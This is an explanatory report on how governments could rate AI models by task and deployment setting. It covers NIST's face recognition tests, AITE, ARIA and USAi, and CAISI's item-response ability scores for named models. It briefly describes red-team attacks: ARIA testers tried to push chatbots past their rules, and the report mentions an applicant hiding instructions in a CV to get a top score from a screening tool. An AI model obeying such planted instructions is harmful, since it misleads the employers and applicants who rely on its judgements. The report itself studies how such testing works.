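# Government ratings of AI models by task and deployment setting

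## What is a government rating of an AI model, and who could issue one?

A government rating of an AI model is a grade or profile that a public body derives from test results to give users a judgement they can act on, much like the safety stars on a new car. The ratings discussed here would cover general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and coding assistants, which people use for many different tasks. As of December 2026, no government runs a full scheme of this kind. Several run parts of one: they test models for dangerous abilities, measure software on particular tasks, or have begun to approve private testers.

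A company can use the same model to draft its emails and to screen its job applicants. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, use this example to argue that only the screening may need an independent check. The sender usually reads an email before it goes out and can fix clumsy wording in a minute. A rejected applicant may never learn that software played a part, and the same fault can repeat across thousands of applications. The two jobs also need different tests. According to *Purpose of Evaluation*, from the US telecommunications policy agency NTIA, what counts as discrimination depends on the law and norms of the field. A test of the screening tool therefore has to start from employment law.

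If a rater averaged the two jobs into one grade, a model that writes well but screens badly could earn the same B as one with the opposite strengths, and an employer could not tell which to buy. A useful rating therefore has to specify the deployment setting, meaning the model's task, users, tools and supervision, and the consequences of its errors.

### Evaluation, rating, certification and their neighbours

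The terms used in AI testing are not yet settled. In a 2026 draft on measuring AI systems, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was still asking the public how to define testing, evaluation, validation and verification. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), written for NIST, sets out the more settled terms of ordinary product testing. The table combines those terms with the ones used for AI.

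| Term | The claim | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation: a planned test of what a model or system can do or how it behaves | We tested this version in this way, and these were the results | The tester |
| Benchmark: a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, for comparing many models | These tasks and this rule give a fair comparison | The benchmark's designers; whoever runs it answers for each score |
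| Rating: a published grade or profile based on evaluation results | This tool is good, middling or poor for this job in this setting | The body that publishes the grade |
| Certification | This product meets the written requirements | A certifier independent of both maker and user |
| Accreditation | This tester or certifier is competent for this kind of work | An accreditation body |
| Licensing | The holder may lawfully sell, use or test this | A public authority acting under a statute |

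In Carnahan and Phelps's scheme, a test only provides information. In a separate step, attestation, someone reviews the evidence and states that the product fulfils the requirements. This statement is called a supplier's declaration of conformity if the manufacturer makes it, and a certification if an independent body does. The results that AI developers publish about their own models are closest to a supplier's declaration, but only loosely, since there is seldom an agreed requirement to conform to. Carnahan and Phelps write that such declarations generally suit products whose failure does little harm, or markets with suitable penalties and ways to withdraw faulty goods. By that standard, a developer's own statement may be enough for the email drafter but is much less adequate for the applicant screener.

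A rating, unlike a certificate, does not need a pass mark, which matters because AI has so few agreed requirements on which to base one. A rating can also record that a product is poor, which no manufacturer would pay a certifier to do.

A government that owns a scheme also does not have to do the testing. The US Environmental Protection Agency runs the Energy Star label for efficient appliances but relies on independent certifiers to check the products. Schemes may also include surveillance, which means repeat checks, such as on goods taken from shops, that keep an earlier statement valid.

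Licensing is legally binding. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that an American agency's criteria for certifying or restricting models would probably count as substantive rules, and therefore that the agency would have to consult the public on a draft and show that its criteria were neither arbitrary nor capricious. A voluntary rating that restricts nobody would presumably face fewer procedural requirements. Current American bills would often license the tester rather than the model. These testers, called independent verification organizations, would be private bodies that test or audit AI systems.

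### What the grade would describe

Capability is what a model can do when competently prompted and equipped. A safeguard is a measure that stops a model from giving harmful help, or stops outsiders from hijacking it. Reliability is how consistently a system performs across repeated runs and small changes in its input. For the applicant screener, capability is how well it can match a work history to a job's requirements. Its safeguards determine whether an applicant can get a top score by hiding instructions in a CV. Reliability is whether the same CV gets the same verdict each time.

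Strength in one of these does not predict strength in the others, and the same result can be good or bad depending on who reads it. A security evaluator who finds that a model is highly skilled at breaking into computers reports a danger, but a firm looking for holes in its own software could see that skill as a reason to use the model. Reliability has advocates too. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton University researchers told NIST that their findings on the reliability of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy, bore directly on the agency's draft guidance for automated benchmark tests.

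A test can cover a model or a whole system. A model is the trained AI itself, while a system is the model with its instructions, tools, safeguards and human supervision as used in practice. Employers run systems. Carnahan and Phelps point out that a standard covering only a coffee pot's cord, and not its heating element, cannot show that the pot is electrically safe. Much AI testing is similarly incomplete. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) finds that current practice almost everywhere examines a model's outputs, and so misses who uses the system, for what purpose, under what conditions and with what oversight. NIST's ARIA programme, which studies the risks and impacts of AI, tries to go further. NIST describes three levels of work, which are model testing, red-teaming (in which testers deliberately attack a system) and field testing.

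Kalkar and colleagues take the strictest position, that each finding should apply only to a stated version, purpose, set of users and division of human authority, and never to a developer, a model family or a brand. Taken literally, this would leave a public rater with little to publish, since two employers seldom have quite the same set-up. A standard scheme for every type of model and all its uses is no more practical. Huang (2022), in *Creating an AI Testbed for Government*, called this "extremely challenging" and proposed a testbed only for AI that the government buys to serve citizens. A workable rating would probably grade a model inside a few typical systems and describe the set-up beside the grade, so that buyers can judge how similar their own set-up is.

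### Who could issue one

In the United States, NIST is the obvious candidate to issue ratings. *U.S. Standards System* describes it as a non-regulatory agency within the Commerce Department, founded in 1901, and the country's national measurement institute. It can take measurements and publish guidance, but it has no general power to make a company hand over or withdraw a model. Under the federal regulations in the eCFR, NIST accepts requests to accredit testing and certification bodies only when US law directs it to, when another agency asks, or when an American industry has to meet a mandatory foreign requirement and the private sector offers no satisfactory alternative.

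NIST's AI evaluation center began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary announced that it would be renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, after the federal government replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*). Its mandate has hardly changed. It makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, compares American systems with those of adversaries, and helps industry write voluntary standards.

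None of the duties listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page concerns helping an employer choose a screening tool. CAISI does have testing agreements with AI developers, which a rater would want. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* lists agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but doubts that the resulting evaluations are independent of industry. CAISI is also tiny, and by November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The halt in publishing is the most awkward of these problems for a body that might one day publish grades.

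The British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government's evaluator of advanced models. According to the encyclopedia entry *Artificial intelligence safety institute*, both countries set up their institutes in November 2023, around the time of that month's AI Safety Summit. UK AISI belongs to an international network of government evaluators, and in 2025 it and Singapore led a joint test of AI agents. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) looked at who did what in that test. Kenya's institute built tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but they found no record that it ran any models. Governments can evidently share the work of testing, but it is less clear whether each could repeat the test alone and so vouch for a grade of its own.

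Other countries offer little that a rater could adopt unchanged. In the twenty jurisdictions that *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) surveys, companies that build or deploy models mostly check themselves. Where independent checks exist, governments have borrowed them from related fields. For example, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates asks licensed financial institutions for a yearly outside review of their AI suppliers' cybersecurity, which extends ordinary supplier management to AI. Dubai's financial centre has a more explicit certification scheme, based on the powers of its data protection commissioner. Neither produces public grades of models by task.

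### The case for a public rater

Buyers have trouble judging the quality of AI models. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes AI capability as a credence good, the economists' term for something whose quality customers must largely take on trust, with benchmark scores as a proxy. A firm can try a model for an afternoon, but Kalkar and colleagues point out that it rarely has the information from the developer that it would need to test the model properly in its own workplace. Public agencies have the same difficulty. All Tech Is Human's *The Missing Ingredient in Government AI* says there are few credible ways to find out whether a system works for a government task, and suggests testing leading models on real policy and eligibility questions and publishing the results for each one.

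Developers largely control what gets assessed, who runs the tests, who pays for them, which results the public sees and how those results are interpreted. A company that picks its own benchmarks has an incentive to pick flattering ones. Even if every company is honest, buyers can't compare two companies' models when each reports different tests.

Evaluation results are also close to a public good. Once someone publishes a sound comparison, every buyer can use it at no extra cost, so no single buyer has much reason to pay for it. Similarly, NIST says that the common tasks, data and metrics in its own evaluations reduce the total overhead of research.

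This last argument supports public funding more strongly than public testers. ARC Prize Foundation's *Benchmarks Matter*, a 2025 submission on US policy, urges the government to work through existing laboratories and benchmark organisations instead of building from scratch, much as it already funds outside research. The foundation is itself a benchmark organisation and so has an interest in the answer, but the argument doesn't depend on that interest. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* instead asks Congress for a permanent agency with well-paid, nonpartisan technical staff. It focuses on frontier capabilities and risks to security and public safety, so it makes a better case for the work CAISI already does than for grading office tools. Besides money, a public body could provide independence from the market. Dave and colleagues note that evaluators may face conflicts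 of interest when they take payment from the companies they assess or sell them other services.

### The main doubts

People may trust a government grade more than the test behind it justifies. In 2026 NIST began testing AI models on data that their developers have not seen, and it warns in its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* that the results are not endorsements and that scores on its few tasks should not be expected to carry over to new ones. That disclaimer is reasonable for a measurement laboratory, but it fits poorly with a rating, which is meant to guide a choice. An employer who sees an official A for applicant screening may well treat it as clearance, and may keep doing so after changing the instructions, dropping the human reviewer or moving the tool to another country. Printing the test conditions on the label would help, but only if employers read them.

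A second worry is that new models may come out faster than a rater can assess them. Kalkar and colleagues cite a figure that leading laboratories release a new model about every two months on average, and they would want a new assessment whenever an updated version goes into use. A rater that needed three months per model would often be grading products that customers were already replacing. Tests also become less reliable, because once a score affects sales, developers train towards it and it becomes a poorer measure of what it was meant to track. An old grade still has some value while the old version remains in use, but the rater has to budget for testing that never ends.

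Finally, private evaluators already publish comparisons. Stanford's HELM scores many models on a shared set of measures, and Arena ranks them by which answers people prefer. METR, a nonprofit, studies models at OpenAI and Anthropic before release. A public body that only reproduced their rankings would be hard to justify. But most of this work covers the model rather than the system built around it. The employer with a pile of applications can look up how the underlying model generally compares with others, but will find much less on how a screening tool built on it treats applicants when a hurried recruiter supervises it.

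## Which government programmes already test software for particular tasks?

NIST has tested face recognition software since 2000, so a border agency can consult official results before buying it. Employers have no such official test for applicant-screening tools. NIST's face recognition tables are closer to ratings by task and setting than anything a government now publishes about general-purpose models. Two more recent NIST programmes apply parts of the method to newer kinds of AI. One scores models on data their developers have never seen, and the other has people try chatbots on everyday tasks. The General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's central purchasing agency, runs a platform where other agencies can try models before buying them.

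### Face recognition

In 2023, NIST renamed the part of its Face Recognition Vendor Test that deals with identity the "Face Recognition Technology Evaluation". Companies and universities from any country can take part for free. A developer sends compiled software, which NIST runs on its own computers. The software must turn a photograph into a template, a compact numerical description of the face, then compare templates to produce a similarity score. NIST does not train or adjust the software, or need to know how the software works.

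The photographs come from visa applications, police bookings, border crossings and requests for immigration benefits. NIST does not give them to developers, so developers cannot train on them. Government records usually show whether two photographs are of the same person, so NIST could score millions of comparisons without paying experts to label them. Few of the tasks that people give a general-purpose model come with so many known answers.

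NIST tests two uses of face recognition software separately. In one-to-one verification, the software checks a claimed identity, as when a passport gate compares a traveller with the photograph in the passport. In one-to-many search, it looks for an unknown face in a gallery of known ones, as when police compare a suspect with a file of mugshots. In verification, the software can make a false match, where it accepts two different people as the same person, or a false non-match, where it rejects two photographs of one person.

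The balance between these errors depends on the threshold, which is the similarity score above which the software declares a match. A higher threshold lets fewer impostors through but turns away more honest travellers. A claim that software is "99% accurate" therefore means little unless the seller also gives the threshold. Developers also use different scales for their similarity scores, so NIST sets each algorithm's threshold separately to produce the same rate of false matches, such as one in a million. It can then fairly compare how often each algorithm misses a true match.

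A match threshold strict enough for a passport gate can be far too loose for a police search. If face recognition software makes one false match per million comparisons, an impostor would almost never get through the gate, where the software makes one comparison per traveller. But police who used the same threshold to compare one face with 12 million mugshots could expect about twelve wrong names from every search. NIST therefore reports searches in separate tables. It also distinguishes searches that return only candidates above a threshold from those that give an investigator a ranked list, however weak the best candidate is.

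The tables are also separated by kind of photograph, which partly describes the deployment setting. Visa photographs and mugshots are mostly well lit and taken from the front, while border officers' webcams often photograph people at an angle or against a bright window. An airport authority can look up just the results for border photographs.

Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people for *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (December 2019), NIST's best-known face recognition study. They found that false match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, which an average rate can conceal. With a hundredfold difference, a threshold that gave one false match in 10,000 comparisons for one group could give one in 100 for another. The rates were highest for people from East Asia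 and from West and East Africa, and lowest for Eastern Europeans, although several algorithms developed in China had low rates for East Asian faces. Women had more false matches than men.

False non-matches varied much less, usually by a factor of under three. The pattern depended on the photographs, so the same group could do relatively well in one setting and badly in another. In American mugshots, Black and white people had the lowest rates. In the lower-quality border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean had higher rates than others. Some of the one-to-many algorithms showed no detectable difference in false positives, which is a good reason to publish results by product instead of judging face recognition in general.

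Those figures describe software from 2019 and earlier. NIST now updates its tables as new algorithms arrive, and those for one-to-one software include false match rates by sex, age and region of birth. In 2018 NIST reported that the best software failed in about 0.2% of mugshot searches, compared with 4% in 2014. By 2025 the leading algorithms failed to put the right person first in roughly 0.1% of searches against a gallery of 12 million people. These results are for good photographs, so they are limited evidence of how the same software would perform on a grainy still from a shop camera.

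The algorithm in NIST's table may also differ from the one a customer gets. Developers choose what to submit, and they may send a research prototype that is too slow or expensive to sell. A police force may be using a version several years older than the one that ranked highly. Even with the same algorithm, the customer chooses the threshold, the cameras and the gallery of photographs to search, and decides how carefully someone checks the result. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams after software linked his driving licence photograph to shop-camera footage of another man. Either a better algorithm or an officer who treated the match as a lead might have prevented the arrest.

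NIST sets no pass mark and does not endorse the leading products, so its testing method is a more useful precedent for rating general-purpose models than any judgement it makes. Face recognition is also unusually easy to grade, because the task barely changes from year to year and two photographs either show the same person or do not.

### The Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation

NIST's newest programme, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), still uses sequestered data but lets outsiders supply the tasks. NIST (2026) announced it on 27 July 2026. An organisation can become a "data provider" by supplying a dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it. It then learns how leading models do on its own problem without having to build a test. "Model providers" submit models and learn how they compare with others on the same data. A group of employers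 could, in principle, supply old job applications and find out which models judge them best.

In its road map for the programme, NIST (2026) promises a leaderboard that gives each model's name and score with a measure of uncertainty, and it hopes eventually to run hundreds of tests. NIST's *AITE Overview* adds that the agency will post results for every submitted system and identify the organisation behind it. If it does, a company will find it hard to submit several versions and show only the best one. The choice of tasks worries me less than it might in a commercial ranking, but it is still biased because in the early phases NIST will select datasets partly by how easy they are to add. Tasks whose owners have tidy data and are willing to share it will come first, even if other tasks matter more to buyers.

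The first three tasks all involve images. As of August 2026, NIST had published scores for only one model, which it calls "Example Model 1" and describes as an open-source model released in autumn 2025. The table shows the model's results, from NIST's *AITE Test Results*, next to the score a model could get without looking at the images. Lower scores are better in all three tests.

| Task | Trials | Example model's error score (95% interval) | Score without looking |
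|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dot control | 641 | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) | 0.22 or less |
| Human genome variant curation | 10,000 | 0.56 (0.55 to 0.57) | 0.50 |
| Public safety event recognition | 3,000 | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10) | 1.00 |

Quantum dots are tiny semiconductor structures that can trap single electrons, and experts spend a long time tuning them by hand. In this test the model sees part of a diagram of a device's electrical response and gives the probability that it shows no dot, a single dot or a double dot. According to NIST's *Quantum Dot Control* (2026), four experts independently checked the labels. The score for each image is the average squared gap between the model's three probabilities and the correct ones:

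error = [(p₁ − y₁)² + (p₂ − y₂)² + (p₃ − y₃)²] / 3

Here p stands for the model's probabilities and y for the correct ones. A model that always gave each option a probability of one third would score at most 2/9, or about 0.22. The example model did worse, which suggests that it was often confident and wrong.

The genome test shows the model an image of DNA sequencing data and a list of variants, places where a person's DNA supposedly differs from a reference genome. The task is to determine whether every variant on the list is correct. NIST's *Human Genome Variant Curation* (2026) explains that the images come from difficult regions of the genome because most of the genome contains no variants. The score is the average of two error rates, one for accepting faulty lists and one for rejecting sound ones. A model that accepted every list would score 0.50, because it would be wrong on all the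 faulty lists and right on all the sound ones. The example model scored 0.56, which is worse than random guessing.

Its good result came in the public safety test, where a model sees three frames from a video and says whether they show evidence of an emergency. The scoring rule is peculiar. NIST's *Public Safety Visual Event Recognition* (2026) sets the cost of a false alarm at 20 times the cost of a missed event, and assumes that real events make up 1% of cases. After NIST scales the result so that a system that never raises the alarm scores 1, the formula becomes:

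score = miss rate + 1,980 × false alarm rate

The multiplier is 20 × 0.99 / 0.01, or 1,980. With at most 3,000 trials without an event, a single false alarm would add at least 0.66 to the score. If NIST applied the published weights, the example model's 0.07 means that it raised no false alarms and missed about 7% of events. A fire service might well prefer the opposite weights, since a dispatcher can dismiss a false alarm in seconds. If a miss were weighted 20 times as heavily as a false alarm, the multiplier would fall to about 5, and a different model could rank first.

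The test also leaves out much of what a dispatcher has to do. The videos are scripted, and when one contains an event, the three frames show its beginning, middle and end. A real monitoring system would have to find those moments in hours of footage. NIST calls the task a basic ability and plans to add harder tasks.

So far AITE has shown little more than that its testing process works. Its results cover one unnamed model from 2025, so buyers cannot use them to compare models, and they are a poor guide to what the best models of late 2026 can do. NIST's warning that scores may not carry over to new tasks applies especially to a set of three. NIST expects that some generalisation may become possible in some circumstances once it has many datasets.

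### ARIA

Software can mark all three AITE tasks automatically because each has a correct answer. Planning a weekend trip has no correct answer, and a plan that looks fine to an engineer may be useless to the person taking the trip. NIST's ARIA programme tries to measure how well AI works for people in uses like this. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes the programme's pilot, to which five organisations submitted seven applications. These were chatbots built for a purpose, so ARIA, unlike AITE, tested systems rather than models.

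Each application addressed one or more of three scenarios. In "TV Spoilers", it had to give information about a series without revealing the plot. In "Meal Planner", it had to suggest recipes that fit a person's diet, and in "Pathfinder", it had to give travel advice. The subjects are deliberately trivial. According to the pilot report from NIST (2025), a spoiler stands in for private or dangerous information, a forbidden ingredient for the risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias, and an invented landmark for a model's confident false statements. This is a sensible way to avoid handling real secrets, but nobody has shown that a chatbot that withholds spoilers will also protect medical records.

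NIST tested the applications at three levels. In model testing, it sent them a fixed script of prompts. In red-teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules, for example by getting it to describe a driving route from San Diego to Honolulu. In field testing, people used it as they might at home and stopped when they had what they needed. An application broke the rules if it released forbidden information or withheld permitted information, so it could not score well by refusing everything.

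The results came from testers and annotators. Testers filled in questionnaires about whether the answers were helpful, accurate and complete, and red-teamers also reported how many of their attacks had worked. Seven trained annotators separately read the 508 conversations and recorded things such as rule violations, outdated information and padding. The two groups' judgements can differ, because a user may like a recipe without noticing that it contains an allergen.

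NIST combines all these answers in what it calls a measurement tree. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *Branching Out* and apply it to three of the pilot's applications, using responses from 19 field testers and 51 red-teamers. They first convert every answer to a scale from 0 to 10, on which higher numbers mean more risk. They then combine the answers to each question into one score, the question scores into one score for annotators and another for users, and those two into a score for the testing level. Most of these steps use a mean, and field testing also uses medians. The overall score, however, is the highest of the three levels' scores.

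The meal planner scored 6.30 in model testing, 3.39 in red-teaming and 2.80 in field testing. Its overall risk was the worst of these scores, 6.30, whereas their average would have been 4.16. Using the worst score makes sense if strengths in one area should not offset a serious weakness in another. But the highest of three uncertain scores tends to be one that came out too high by chance. The 6.30 was based on a small sample, and the scripted prompts all concerned a single Fourth of July barbecue.

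People who used the meal planner were fairly happy with it, and their questionnaires produced a risk score of only 2.03. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed faults that annotators caught, that the model may handle scripted prompts badly, or that the script may not resemble real use. The television application showed the reverse pattern, scoring 2.29 in model testing and 4.29 in field testing. Judged by the field tests, a rater who ran only the script would have overstated the meal planner's risk and understated the television application's.

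Anyone looking at the tree can trace a bad overall score back to the questions that produced it. Ranking systems is harder, because under the rule that Greenberg and colleagues define, one tree ranks below another only if its score is no higher at every point. If one screening tool resisted attacks better but a rival pleased its users more, the rule would leave them unranked, which is accurate but frustrating for an employer who has to choose. Mark Przybocki, a NIST division chief, told GovCIO Media & Research, in *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, that a single number is often not enough to describe how an AI system performs. He said future versions will let agencies and industries adjust the scores to their own tolerance for risk.

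Buyers cannot base a purchase on the pilot's figures, because NIST did not name the three applications, each performed a different task, and the scores have no margins of error. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* says that the programme is not designed for operational, oversight, reporting or certification purposes. The programme's most useful product may be its method. In September 2026 NIST issued an *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which sets out the components of an ARIA-style test for others to use.

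### USAi and the agreement with CAISI

Federal employees can use GSA's USAi platform for their actual work, whereas ARIA's testers planned meals that they might never cook. GSA launched USAi in August 2025 as a free service for all federal agencies, with tools for chat, writing code and summarising documents. In its launch announcement, GSA says that agencies can use the platform to measure performance and find the strengths and limitations of different AI systems before deciding what to buy. For instance, a benefits office could give several models the same old case files and see which one produces summaries that its caseworkers would accept.

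This brings the test closer to the deployment setting than any of NIST's programmes do. But the announcement describes a place to run comparisons, with no standard way of running them. The promised dashboards and usage analytics can show that staff use a tool every day, but not that its answers are right. Two agencies could also test the same model on similar work, reach opposite conclusions and be unable to tell whether the model, the instructions or the marking made the difference.

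GSA's March 2026 agreement with CAISI addresses this gap. CAISI will help GSA and its partner agencies develop ways to evaluate performance, security and functionality in users' real workflows, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026). The work is to produce guidelines for assessing a system before deployment and tools that each agency can use afterwards to measure performance against its own mission. The tools would be especially valuable because none of the NIST programmes follows a product after a customer starts using it.

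The platform is in service, but it is unclear how much of the rest has reached agencies. The March announcement set no deadlines, and ABC News reported in November that CAISI had since stopped publishing its research. The two agencies also did not promise to publish the comparisons that agencies make. If a benefits office finds that a model invents details in one summary out of fifty, a state government considering the same model may never hear of it. CAISI's published assessments of named models are separate work and cover general capabilities more than office tasks.

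| | Face recognition tests | AITE | ARIA pilot | USAi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who submits what | Developers send compiled algorithms | Data providers bring datasets and tasks; model providers bring models | Five organisations submitted seven applications | GSA offers AI tools; agencies bring their own work |
| Source of test material | Sequestered government photographs | Sequestered datasets, at first on quantum dots, genomes and staged emergencies | Scripted prompts, attacks by red-teamers and conversations with field testers | Whatever each agency chooses to try |
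| What it measures | False matches and false non-matches, by use and type of photograph | Error on each task, with a separate scoring rule for each | Risk on a scale from 0 to 10, from annotators' and testers' answers | Performance as each agency defines it, plus usage |
| What is public | Regularly updated results for named algorithms | Scores for one unnamed example model as of August 2026 | The method and scores for three unnamed applications | Descriptions of the platform and the CAISI agreement, but no model comparisons in either |
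| What a result does not claim | That the product on sale is the same algorithm, or will do as well with other cameras and thresholds | NIST's endorsement, or similar performance on new tasks | A ranking, a certification or fitness for operational use | That a model will suit another agency's work |

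## How does CAISI score a model overall, and what does the score leave out?

CAISI, which is helping GSA compare AI systems on agencies' own work, also tests named models. It combines each model's results on a set of benchmarks into one ability score. In May 2026 it gave the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. It also estimated that DeepSeek's model was about eight months behind the best American ones. No other US government publication comes as close to an overall grade for a general-purpose model, so an employer who wants software to screen job applicants might reasonably ask how much better a model with 460 more points would do that job.

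### How the ability score works

CAISI's older models never took some of its newer tests, so a simple average would favour whichever models had the easier ones. CAISI deals with this through item response theory, a statistical method from school testing that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together from right and wrong answers. In a common version, the chance that a model gets a task right is:

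P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability and b is the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of success. The task's discrimination, a, determines how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. A task with high discrimination separates models just above its difficulty from those just below it. When discrimination is low, as on an ambiguously worded question, weak models often succeed and strong ones often fail.

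CAISI's scale is based on the odds of success, or the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Under the formula, the odds are exp(a(θ − b)). If two models try the same task, dividing one model's odds by the other's cancels the difficulty b and leaves exp(a(θ₁ − θ₂)). CAISI sets the scale so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds by 10, as in Elo chess ratings. On that scale, a is ln(10)/400, or about 0.0058, for every task.

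Suppose the weaker of two models solves a task half the time, so that its odds are 1 to 1. A lead of 200 points multiplies the odds by the square root of 10, or about 3.16, so the stronger model succeeds 3.16/4.16 of the time, or 76%. With a lead of 400 points its odds are 10 to 1, and it succeeds about 91% of the time. The same lead is worth less, in percentage points, on tasks that are very easy or very hard for the weaker model:

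| Weaker model's success rate | Stronger model, 200 points ahead | Stronger model, 400 points ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 53% |
| 50% | 76% | 91% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% |

In the bottom row, a 200-point lead adds only seven percentage points to the success rate, but it cuts failures from one in ten to about one in thirty. That could matter a great deal to an employer whose staff do not check every result.

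CAISI estimates the scores from a grid showing how each model did on each task. It uses a computer to find the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the grid. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, so DeepSeek's 800 is not a mark out of some maximum. Adding 100 points to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged.

CAISI uses the simplest version of the method, in which a is the same for all tasks, and says that it predicts results well. The drawback for buyers is that if two models take the same tasks, their scores depend only on how many they solve, after any weighting, not which ones. On a test with 50 programming tasks and 50 reading tasks, all weighted equally, a model that solved 45 programming tasks and 25 reading tasks would get the same ability score as one that solved 25 programming tasks and 45 reading tasks, because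 both solved 70.

Averages hide the same difference and cannot handle missing tests, so this isn't a reason to go back to them. NIST's guidance on the statistics of AI evaluations, AI 800-3, recommends that evaluators state which statistical model they use. CAISI has done that, so outsiders can see what it assumes.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight-month lag

CAISI first evaluated DeepSeek in 2025, when it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. GovConExec's *NIST Review* reports that the DeepSeek models trailed the American ones on performance, cost, security and adoption. DeepSeek has since replaced those models, so the results are now mostly of historical interest.

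DeepSeek V4 Pro is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download the trained model and run it. CAISI (2026) ran it on cloud servers with the developer's recommended settings, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that nothing was wrong with the set-up. It used nine benchmarks in five domains. Here are the results for V4 and three American models, two from OpenAI and one, Opus 4.6, from Anthropic:

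| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench (held-out) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held-out) | 79% | 63% | No score | 46% |
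| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| All | Ability score (95% interval) | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

The cyber benchmark has 285 security puzzles. CAISI gave V4 only some of them and estimated the rest of that score with item response theory. In SWE-Bench Verified, a model fixes reported bugs in open-source software. In PortBench, which CAISI built and has not released, it rewrites a program in another programming language. ARC-AGI-2 comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, and its "semi-private" tasks may have reached a few third parties.

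The eight-month figure comes from a chart of ability scores against release dates, based on 35 models and 16 benchmarks. V4 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. CAISI also drew a trend line through each country's leading models, and the American line is generally ahead by roughly eight months.

Some of the nine benchmarks contribute much more than others to the differences in score. All four models scored at least 90% on the three mathematics tests, so these tests barely distinguish them. On FrontierScience, only seven percentage points separate the best from the worst, although the same models are 511 points apart overall. Most of the spread comes from security puzzles, rewriting programs and abstract reasoning. CAISI gives each domain equal weight, and two of its five domains are about computer code.

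Opus 4.6 leads V4 by 199 points, almost exactly the 200 in the worked example. If the statistical model were exactly right, Opus would have the better chance on every task. Opus did much better on PortBench, but V4 scored slightly higher on FrontierScience and on all three mathematics tests. Each of V4's leads is small enough to be luck. Even so, the 199 points should matter little to someone who wants help with olympiad problems.

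### What V4 costs

CAISI found that V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. It chose GPT-5.4 mini because that was the only American model left after it excluded those that performed significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token (the unit of text by which developers charge). The comparison covers only tasks that both models solved, so it omits the cost of failed attempts. It also leaves out the two held-out tests: PortBench, because the method cannot yet handle partial marks, and ARC-AGI-2, because of a technical fault in the GPT-5.4 mini run. The cost finding therefore comes entirely from public tests.

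Comparing V4 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 gives a very different result. UK AISI estimated that, on security problems both models could solve reliably, V4 cost $0.28 per task and Opus cost $12.50. The two models had similar scores on UK AISI's short security tasks, but Opus is much more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini.

Which model is cheaper also depends on the job. CAISI lists V4 at $1.74 per million new input tokens and $3.48 per million output tokens, and GPT-5.4 mini at $0.75 and $4.50. If screening an application takes 2,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens, a thousand applications would cost about $4.18 with V4 and $2.40 with GPT-5.4 mini. V4 would be cheaper if both models produced long reasoning before answering.

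### The dispute over held-out tests

According to CAISI, DeepSeek's own results imply a lag much shorter than eight months, since they put V4 roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that DeepSeek itself said V4 was three to six months behind the leading models. The two sides therefore disagree by about two to five months, rather than six.

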